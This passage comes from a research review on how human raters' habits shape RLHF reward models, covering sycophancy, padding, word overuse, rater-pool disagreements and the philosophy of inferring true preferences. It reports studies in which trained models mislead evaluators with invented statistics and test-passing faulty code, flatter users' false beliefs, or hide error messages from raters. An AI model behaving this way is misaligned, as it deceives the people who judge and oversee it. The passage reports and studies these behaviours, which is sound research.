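| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the middle column, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. They still used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they were not putting in less effort. The trained model invented evidence that evaluators found more convincing, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself mid-argument. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote.

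Later work casts doubt on whether these results are a natural by-product of ordinary RLHF, as researchers have widely cited them to be. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the passage, so it could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. The training code also cut the policy's passages to under 500 tokens, which by GPT-4o's estimate made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. Under these conditions, the policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time and argued for it.

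Chandna and colleagues then reran the version based on Arena votes with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy fell back to little better than chance. They did not rerun the other two versions. In programming, the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they said they would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect there.

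Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply published in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique. They argue that developers with less computing power often cut long inputs, and that real raters don't have time to check long documents either. The second point is partly persuasive, but the original paper presented its training as standard practice and did not mention that the reward model was not given the passage.

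Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their critique does not change the findings on how people responded to the finished texts. They dispute how typical the training was. Together, the two studies suggest that access to the evidence explains much of the difference in their results. Training improved the argument without changing accuracy when neither the policy nor the reward model could find out the right answer, but being right was an easier way to score well when both had the full text.

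### Agreement with the user

People often reveal what they believe when they ask a question, and a rater may prefer the answer that agrees. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give two possible reasons in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Raters may find agreement kinder or more supportive, even if they don't share the belief. Or they may hold the same mistaken belief, so the agreeing answer looks correct to them, and a developer would need a model of what raters believe to tell the difference.

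The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such data produce more sycophantic models than data from independent raters, but did not test this. The raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs were independent, and they chose the flattering version only about half the time. By contrast, Chatbot Arena visitors and chatbot users who rate a reply are judging answers to their own prompts.

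In the best-known failure of this kind, an update made GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update in spring 2025. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in training. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about Wen and colleagues' experiment, but they agree that production systems have learned to mislead people. They attribute this to training on feedback from users, not from hired annotators. The GPT-4o case is therefore weak evidence about paid raters.

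Shapira and colleagues work out when preference training will make a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the probability that the reference model endorses it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the answers that agree with the user and m₀ the average over those that correct the user, with β as in the RLHF objective above. (Their paper uses β for the inverse.) For the best policy under that objective,

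change in p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher than every correction, which corresponds to winning 55% of comparisons, and β is 0.1. A reference model that endorsed the false belief 20% of the time will then endorse it 65% of the time after training, while one that started at 1% will reach only about 7%. The increases differ because of the factor p(1 − p), which is small when the model almost never endorses the belief.

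Scores vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, and the exponential gives the most weight to the highest scores. With a small β, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make a policy more sycophantic even if corrections score better on average. With a large β, whether the policy becomes more sycophantic depends only on whether agreeing answers score higher on average.

If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the reward model will favour agreement on average exactly when the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction, averaged across pairs, is above zero. Agreement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine corrections 60% of the time each but beats a tenth, exceptionally good one only 1% of the time. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are about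 −0.1, so the reward model slightly favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above accuracy. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the answers that endorsed the error scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%.

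The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer endorsed the user's error more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Overall, a version of the model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

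These scores come from reward models, and Shapira and colleagues collected no new human choices. A reward model can give agreement higher scores because raters preferred it, but also because the model lacks the information needed to identify a good correction.

### Guessing in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of admitting that it did not know. Its tests in autumn 2026 found large differences among leading models.

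Raters' dislike of hedging could contribute to the high rates, but the test can't show whether it does. Training on questions with checkable answers, which involves no raters, also encourages guessing if wrong answers score no lower than "I don't know". Developers may also disagree about how often a useful assistant should decline to answer.

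## Do different groups of raters teach models different values?

A preference that most people hold should persist when a different group of raters makes the choices, while one that comes from a single group's habits should weaken or reverse. Researchers can therefore look for rater artifacts by comparing datasets from different groups. Until recently, though, they had to decide in advance which features to compare, such as length or flattery, and could miss any they had not thought of.

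### Finding preferences without listing them first

In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues used a program to look for differences between answers. They converted the two answers in each comparison into text embeddings, lists of 1,536 numbers that represent a text's content, and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these subtracted lists. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that rebuilds its input from a small number of features. They used 32 features for each dataset, with about four active for a typical pair. Because so few can be active at once, each feature tends to capture one recurring difference, such as one answer using lists where the other uses paragraphs.

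GPT-5 read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described what set the answers apart. A smaller model then marked 300 other pairs using only that description, and the researchers dropped the feature if the marks did not match its values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. For each of these, the researchers fitted

P(A wins) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

where z is the feature's value for the pair and ℓ is the difference in word count. The weight β measures how well the feature predicts the winner between answers of equal length. It does not show that the feature caused the choice.

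The researchers tested how much the features, a short list of describable preferences, miss by comparing them with an ordinary reward model on five datasets. They measured prediction with AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. Averaged across the five datasets, the features recovered 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance, but the share ranged from 93% on Chatbot Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

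The features also correspond to reasons that raters give. Some raters in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices in writing. An AI judge matched 60.4% of these explanations to at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so none of this concerns accuracy.

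### Preferences that reverse between datasets

The table gives some of the preferences Movva and colleagues found. The numbers are percentage-point changes in predicted win rate, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Who chose | Raised the win rate | Lowered the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors, on their own prompts | Headings, lists and bold (+19) | Refusing a request (−31) |
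| HH-RLHF | Paid raters | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Complying with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | Participants discussing contentious topics | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversy (−14) |
| Community Alignment | Participants in conversations about values | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Paragraphs in place of lists (−48) |
| Reddit | Forum users, by upvotes | Slang and informal language (+7) | Brief replies without substance (−12) |

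Raters preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting across datasets. The formatting preference is therefore hard to attribute to one unusual rater pool, though it could be a habit shared by everyone who reads answers on a screen. The 19-point preference for formatting on Arena is also much larger than LMSYS's analysis suggests, but LMSYS controlled for each model's overall strength and this regression does not. If stronger models use more formatting, some of the 19 points reflect their other qualities.

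The sharpest conflict is over refusals. Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that one model rightly declined a toxic request while the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the model that complied. Before the researchers relabelled some of the votes, a reward model trained on the original Arena votes picked the right answer on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would get 25%.

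HH-RLHF raters punished compliance with harmful requests, but they also marked down answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, which lost 14 points. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could learn from this to penalise all uncertainty, including honest uncertainty.

Each dataset had its own autoencoder, so the −31 and the −14 describe different features and only their directions can be compared. For a fairer comparison, the researchers had an AI judge mark the same twelve features on 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Several features still had opposite effects in different datasets. Giving a flippant joke instead of advice helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM raters disliked it, and this was the largest effect in PRISM. Reddit users liked answers that took a critical stance and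 stressed harms, but Community Alignment raters disliked them.

Developers often combine such datasets before training. If 60% of one pool prefers the joke and 60% of an equally large pool prefers the serious answer, a reward model trained on both may learn that jokes don't matter, which is true of neither pool. Or it may learn to tell the datasets apart by their prompts and favour jokes only on questions that look like Reddit posts.

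### What a dataset is able to measure

Raters can only choose between the answers they see. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish measurable preferences (how a dataset's paired answers differ) from expressed preferences (the differences that predict which answer wins). Suppose a reward model adds v to the score of any answer that reflects secular values. If both answers in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, v does not affect the difference in scores, r(A) − r(B). The loss is then the same whether v is 5 or −5, so adding more raters cannot correct v.

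Two of the datasets show that what developers can learn about people's values depends heavily on how they generate the answers. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM drew its answers independently from 21 language models, and the answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers with "diverse values", and these differed in substance, for example in whether they recommended luxury or thrift, or discussed social justice. A developer could learn from PRISM that people dislike evasive answers about abortion, but much less about which holiday they would choose.

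A measured preference can also be misleading about raters' values. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, yet 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Judging by the examples, the raters were probably rejecting irrelevant advice, which the model gave because it had been asked for diverse values. When a beginner asked for help building a website, one answer opened with the environmental impact of web hosting. Another answer, about outfits for a formal event, recommended renting or thrift shopping. A reward model trained on the raters' choices could still learn to give lower scores to answers that stress sustainability, even when it is relevant.

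### Different values or different settings?

A defender of preference data could argue that these reversals are not necessarily artifacts, because people may hold different values or want different things in different places. Someone browsing Reddit for amusement may upvote a joke that they would mark down if they were paid to assess an assistant. An Arena visitor who requests an explicit story presumably wants one, while a paid rater has no stake in receiving it.

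The comparisons between datasets can't settle this. Movva and colleagues write the process behind a dataset as a product of three probabilities:

P(prompt) · P(answers | prompt) · P(choice | prompt, answers)

Only the last of the three factors involves the rater's judgement, and even that can depend on the instructions and the occasion. Reddit, Arena and HH-RLHF differ in all three. To isolate the effect of the raters, a researcher would have to give different groups the same pairs and instructions.

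Differences within a single dataset come closer to isolating the effect of the raters, because the instructions and the way of generating answers stay the same. Movva and colleagues used the rater identities in Community Alignment to estimate how much each preference varied from person to person. The preference between lists and paragraphs varied by far the most. The average rater clearly favoured lists, but an estimated 18% favoured paragraphs, and a reward model trained on the pooled choices would serve that minority badly.

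Some of the variation is between social groups. In an earlier version of their paper, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) report that the preference about lists varied with age, education and gender. The response to sustainability varied with politics and country, so irrelevance may not fully explain those 34 points. These tests show that groups differed, but the published list does not give the direction or size of each difference. Participants also started their own conversations, so people in different countries may have asked about different things. Even so, the results are better evidence of differences between people than any contrast between Reddit and HH-RLHF.

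### The raters suspected of teaching "delve"

The best-known accusation against a particular group of raters is that they taught ChatGPT to overuse words such as "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024) report in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* that "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in medical abstracts in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. They identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had spiked in this way without an obvious cause. AI companies often recruit raters in Africa and Asia, and some commentators guessed that such words were simply more common in the raters' English, often pointing to Nigerian English.

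Juzek and Ward looked for the words in a collection of texts from different varieties of English and found no variety in which they were especially common. This is weak evidence against the theory, because most varieties had only about a million words of text, which is a small sample for rare words.

They also recruited 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the suspect words. Overall, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference could easily be chance. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they clearly preferred the other version, perhaps because they had already learned to associate the word with AI. The design may have hidden a real preference for the words, since ChatGPT had to insert them into abstracts where they didn't always fit.

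Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with better materials. They had Meta's Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts, using both the base model and a version that had gone through instruction and preference training. The trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. This comparison can't separate the effects of preference training from those of the trained version's other training, so they added an experiment with people.

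Juzek and Ward picked 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length from many machine-written abstracts on the same topics. In each pair, one abstract had far more of the words that the trained model favoured. They excluded abstracts with the most notorious words, including "delve", so the experiment did not test "delve" itself. The 400 participants came from countries in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa. After dropping 46.8% of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, Juzek and Ward had 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

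They call this preference highly significant, but the evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. Their main test gives a probability below 1% that chance alone would produce such a split, but it treats every rating as independent, though each participant judged up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between pairs. Its reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 2.4-point lead over an even split is only about 1.5 standard errors, and chance could easily produce a lead that size. The very small p-value reported for that analysis comes from testing whether the share differs from zero, not from one half.

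If the preference is real, it could do harm despite being small. With β at 0.1, the training objective described earlier would turn a 52.4% preference between two equally likely texts into a 72% chance of writing the favoured one. But the experiment doesn't show that the preference depends on where the raters live, because it had no comparison group from elsewhere. Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, dialect, location or the task itself is responsible. A hurried reader anywhere might take a word like "underscore" as a sign of quality. The participants Juzek and Ward excluded for carelessness may even resemble working raters more than the ones they kept.

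Similar reasoning underlies explanations of other verbal habits. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines chatbots' habit of rejecting one phrasing to assert another. It calls RLHF "probably the decisive" source, but acknowledges that this extrapolates from research on single words.

### Opinions that reward models share

If a reward model's opinions came mainly from its rater pool, models trained on different data should reflect the opinions of different groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven public reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every answer choice, and Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 social groups.

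How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On a second set of questions, from PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is perfect. But the models' rankings of the survey groups, from best matched to worst, were similar, with an average correlation of 0.67, and 0.91 for income groups. The closest matches were with people from the American South with less formal education. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of some group barely changed which opinions it rewarded, and often made the match worse.

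Differences between rater pools do not explain this agreement well. The models came from several developers and were trained on different data, and one of them, UltraRM, came from the project behind UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI. A shared source such as pretraining text could explain the agreement, but so could the way it was measured. A reward model with no preference among the answers would spread its percentages evenly, and so would come closest to the group whose answers were most evenly spread. Several models with weak preferences would then appear to favour the same group. Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so the results describe an older generation of models.

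Biases in reward scores don't always reach the policy. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a reward model scored the same answer about 0.24 points higher when the demographic attribute in the prompt was white or male. That bonus has no effect on training that compares answers only within one prompt, because every answer to the prompt receives it. The reward model also gave higher scores to answers tailored to the group in the prompt, which does teach the policy to treat the groups differently.

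### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model starts from a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigates how much of that learning remains in the reward model. It builds on a 2025 experiment in which several of the same researchers gave reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

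The new study covered ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best. The researchers classified the answers using a psychological word list of agency words, which concern achieving one's own goals (such as "success" and "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the models were not just scoring familiar words highly.

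The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. It was also relative, since even the ten highest-scoring answers from Llama-based models included more communion words than agency words on average (3.67 versus 2.33). Those from Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the underlying language models, before and after instruction training. Llama gave relatively more probability to agency words and Gemma to communion words. In all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of many sizes, the Llama model gave relatively more probability to "Freedom" and the Gemma model to "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

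They then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the two models' scores moved closer together early in training. Gemma's scores rose for words like "choice", and Llama's rose for words like "families". The scores stopped converging about a third of the way through training, and a gap remained. The researchers repeated the training with different amounts of data from another collection and a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen. They also examined a pair of reward models from another team.

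| Base models | Comparisons used in training | Gap in agency and communion at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remained, but tended to shrink with more data |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Much reduced |
| Qwen against Llama or Gemma | 100,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, other team's method | More than 630,000 | Remained large |

Reducing the gap between Llama and Gemma therefore took about 100,000 comparisons, and the same number did not close the gap with Qwen. Buying that many human comparisons would be expensive. The last row is a less direct test because the other team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings.

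Switching between the two collections of comparisons made little difference, so on this one dimension, changing the base model mattered more than changing the preference data. Two developers who start from different base models could train on the same choices from the same raters and still get reward models with different values. A difference between two reward models is therefore weak evidence that their raters differed.

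One-word answers to odd questions are a narrow test, though the 2025 experiment found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens. The 2026 study trained reward models but no policies, so it is unclear how much of the difference would reach a chatbot's ordinary writing. The correction may be slow partly because ordinary comparisons are a poor measure of this preference, since few of them set an answer that favours independence against an equally good one that favours close relationships. Training on pairs written to differ in exactly that way would show whether far fewer than 100,000 comparisons could close the gap.

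## When is a rater's preference an error, and when is it a value?

Calling a regularity in raters' choices an artifact implies that the raters would have chosen differently if they had chosen well. That requires a standard for choosing well, which alignment research rarely supplies. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 widely cited papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% never define or describe values and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. The first figure is approximate, because two readers of the same paper agreed only about 75% of the time on whether it defined values. If a person's preferences are the same as her values, a rater can choose the wrong answer only by pressing the wrong button, and there are no rater artifacts to look for.

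### Three standards for a good choice

By one standard, full information, a rater's choice is an error if she would have chosen differently had she known everything relevant about both answers and had time to use that knowledge. By another, reflection, a choice is an error if the rater disowns her reason for it after thinking it over. By a third, a choice is an error if the other answer would have served the user better, whatever the rater thinks.

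The three tests mostly agree that preferring a padded answer is an error. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, raters who had to write down a reason chose the padded version only about a third of the time, which suggests that better-informed raters reject padding. Few people would defend a choice based on word count, and padding wastes the user's time. But a preference for real detail can be a value. A rater may want a full explanation of insomnia, still want it on reflection, and sleep better after reading it.

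Preferring a wrong answer for its confident tone is an error by all three tests. A rater who chose an answer that firmly names Koror as the capital of Palau would not have chosen it knowing that the capital is Ngerulmud, would not defend having trusted its tone, and did not help the user by choosing it.

A preference for politeness is harder to classify as an error. A courteous phrase contains no factual claim that could be wrong, so a rater who knew all the facts would still prefer it, unless they had mistaken courtesy for competence. On reflection, some raters would keep the preference and others would decide they prefer bluntness. Courtesy can serve the user by making criticism easier to accept, but it can also make criticism easier to miss.

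The standards can also conflict. Suppose one answer promises that a regular bedtime will cure the user's insomnia, another says that it helps many people but not everyone, and people who read the promise keep to the routine more often and sleep better on average. A rater picks the promise because it sounds authoritative. When she learns that it overstates the evidence but works better, she still picks it, because in the user's place she would want the better sleep. After more thought, she decides that a chatbot should never tell people more than the evidence supports, even if they sleep worse. Her first choice was right by the standards of full information and user benefit, but wrong by her own reflective judgement. More facts about the answers wouldn't resolve this conflict, because she already knew the relevant ones when she changed her mind.

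### Do true preferences lie beneath biased choices?

Economists have long argued about a similar problem. Many measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer, but experiments show that preferences shift with irrelevant details. A common response is preference purification, a term that *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) takes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The economist treats inconsistent choices as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and uses the resulting preferences to measure welfare. The best-known version, from Thaler and Sunstein, asks what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

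A developer who estimates how much length sways raters, subtracts that effect and treats the rest as what they value is doing something similar.

Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. They see no psychological evidence for such an agent. In one experiment they discuss, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. The difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which price is too high or too low.

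They also imagine Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on the counter. If he had perfect intelligence, memory and self-control, and knew all published information, he would stop following the display as long as reasoning could establish that one food was better for him overall. But if there is no single correct way to weigh health against enjoyment, reasoning may not settle the choice, and then he breaks no rule by taking whichever food is more prominent. So perfect reasoning would not necessarily reveal a hidden preference for fruit.

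Reflection has the same difficulty. The statistician Leonard Savage found that some of his choices between lotteries violated his theory of rational choice. He redescribed the lotteries, found a related choice he felt surer about, then decided that one of his original preferences was an error and reversed it. Infante and colleagues reply that nothing shows this reasoning led to the uniquely correct answer. He might have started from a different description and revised the other preference instead.

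Despite their objection, they accept that a household makes a mistake when it pays more than it needs to for identical electricity, because prices rank the options independently of anyone's psychology. Preferring the confident wrong answer about Palau is similar to overpaying for electricity, while a taste for longer explanations is closer to the mug example.

Hausman replied that purification needs no inner agent. If someone cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets each one, those facts are enough to conclude that she would avoid them if she were fully rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in their answer, *‘On the Econ within’*, that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

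A defender could go further and define someone's purified preferences as those she would have if her beliefs, aims and choices were changed just enough to make them consistent. That definition works for the sugar binges but not for the mug, because raising the low price and lowering the high one both restore consistency. Similarly, if a rater says she hates padding but keeps choosing it, the definition doesn't determine whether to correct her choices or her stated opinion.

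Infante and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that economists could adjust inconsistent data to fit a useful model without claiming to have uncovered anyone's true preferences. They call this regularisation. It seems the better description of how developers should treat position bias. The raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* favoured the second answer and could not call a tie. A perfect rater would also have to pick between two equally good answers, and always picking the second would break no rule. Developers still have good reason to remove the pattern, because a chatbot's user never sees which answer came second.

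### Why choices alone cannot separate values from habits

Even if people have true preferences, their behaviour can't reveal them without further assumptions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. Her behaviour is p(R). They then imagine an observer who knows what she would do in every possible situation and only has to work out p and R.

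The observer can't rule out any reward function R, however strange, because there is a planner that ignores R and produces exactly the behaviour the person shows. Watching her more wouldn't help, because the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

The same problem arises with less contrived planners. Take a rater who picks the longer answer 69% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to log-odds of 0.8. Let v be how much more she values the longer answer, and b how far length sways her for reasons unrelated to its value to her. Then

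v + b = 0.8

| Account of the rater | v | b | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values detail | 0.8 | 0 | 69% |
| She is indifferent to length and uses it as a shortcut for quality | 0 | 0.8 | 69% |
| She dislikes long answers, but the shortcut outweighs her dislike | −0.8 | 1.6 | 69% |

A million more comparisons would measure the sum more precisely, but we still couldn't tell how much of it is value and how much is error. The split matters a great deal to the rater because, with β at 0.1, a policy trained on her choices writes the longer answer 99.97% of the time. That suits her if she values detail, gains her nothing if she is indifferent, and gives her what she doesn't want if she dislikes long answers.

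Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account of a person yields her behaviour once the program applies p to R, so no account can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd accounts come close to that minimum:

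- She wants nothing, and just behaves as she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and succeeds every time.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and fails every time.

Each of these accounts adds only a short instruction to the description of her behaviour. A sensible account has to add much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing the signs of both her wants and her planner also leaves her behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the description, so we can't use simplicity to tell what she wants from its opposite.

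The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account is the shortest. It also relies on the conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. But the rater's case doesn't depend on this conjecture. The account in which she values detail and the one in which she uses a shortcut each need one number, so neither is clearly simpler.

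Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values from behaviour requires normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. Observation alone can't supply them. They don't think this makes the task hopeless, because people often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally and so must already share many such assumptions.

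### Observations that would help

A researcher could test whether the rater values detail or uses length as a shortcut for judging usefulness by showing her pairs in which the short answer contains everything she needs and the long one adds a genuine explanation. A rater who values detail wants the explanation even though she doesn't need it, while one who uses the shortcut has only been guessing that the long answer is more useful.

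| Further observation | If she values detail | If she uses a shortcut | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give her much more time | Still about 69% | Falls towards 50% | Slower choices are closer to her values |
| Tell her that the short answer is sufficient | Still about 69% | Falls to about 50% | She believes this, and informed choices show what she wants |
| Ask why she chose | She wanted the explanation | She assumed that longer meant better | She knows her reasons and reports them honestly |
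| Give her long answers to her own questions | She reads the extra paragraphs | She skips them | People read what they value |
| Track her eyes before she chooses | She reads the explanation | She glances at its length | The researcher can tell what each step in her thinking means |

Each assumption is plausible but can fail. Extra time may tire the rater or change what she wants. Asking for reasons is also unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes what people say they value.

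The last row resembles their example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand and stays in. She may want to win money, and judge from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he is ahead. She would stay in either way. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but they would first have to know which parts of her thinking represented each.

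If all five tests in the table gave the same answer, a sceptic would have to reject five ordinary assumptions at once to dispute it, which is logically possible but not very persuasive. In practice, however, a typical preference dataset contains none of the observations these tests need.

### Modelling what the rater believed

Another way to recover values is to work out what the rater thought she was choosing. In an early robotics experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved when the hand was in front of a ball, because it appeared to be holding the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that a developer who knew about this mistake could still use the approval by counting it in favour of grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it.

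Their work builds on *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), which analyses raters who see only part of what an AI system did. In one of its examples, the system installs software and the rater sees only a log. The system can suppress error messages, so an empty log may mean that nothing went wrong or that the system hid an error. The rater's feedback depends on how likely she thinks a hidden error is. To use invented figures, suppose she values a clean run at 1 and a failed one at −1, and thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log means a hidden error. She will value the empty log at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a learner treats this as the value of the run itself, hiding an error raises a failed run's score from −1 to 0.8. If the learner accounts for her 10% estimate, it can infer that she dislikes failures whether or not she sees them.

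Lang and Forré doubt that people assign a probability to everything a system might have done. In their model, a person thinks in terms of features, such as whether the hand holds the ball. A behaviour's true worth is the strength of each feature multiplied by how much the person values it, summed over all features. Her feedback reflects the same values, but it depends on how strong she believes each feature is.

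The rater who picks long answers fits this model if the features are useful detail and extra words. Let D be how much she values the detail and W how much she values the words. If she believes that every long answer contains more detail, her choices show only that D + W = 0.8. If she then scores a long answer that she can see is padded the same as the short one, W must be 0 and D must be 0.8. The learner can then give a value of 0 to padding that fooled her, even though she scored it at 0.8. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about what she sees are varied enough to span every combination of features that can occur.

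The proof assumes that the person's feedback is an exact number, and that the learner knows the relevant features and what the person believes about each observation. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify such beliefs precisely. They show that a more flexible model of beliefs can sometimes replace the exact one, and tentatively suggest building it from the internal features of large AI models.

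Modelling raters' beliefs replaces part of a hard question about values with an easier one about beliefs. Researchers can ask a rater whether the longer answer contains advice that the shorter one lacks, and check whether she is right. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because this approach assumes that people value what they think they are getting.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match her true preferences. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting reward models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than reward models trained with existing methods. This supports the approach for accuracy, where a fact can show that the rater was mistaken, but it doesn't show how to identify her true preference about length.

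### Hidden context

The rater's 69% may also be an average over different states of mind. Suppose she is in a hurry for 38% of her comparisons and always picks the longer answer in those. In the other 62% she is careful and picks it half the time. Overall, she will pick it 38% + 31% = 69% of the time. Her hurry is an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context, which is anything that affects the choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. Their other examples include the rater's identity, the instructions she was following, and random lapses of judgement.

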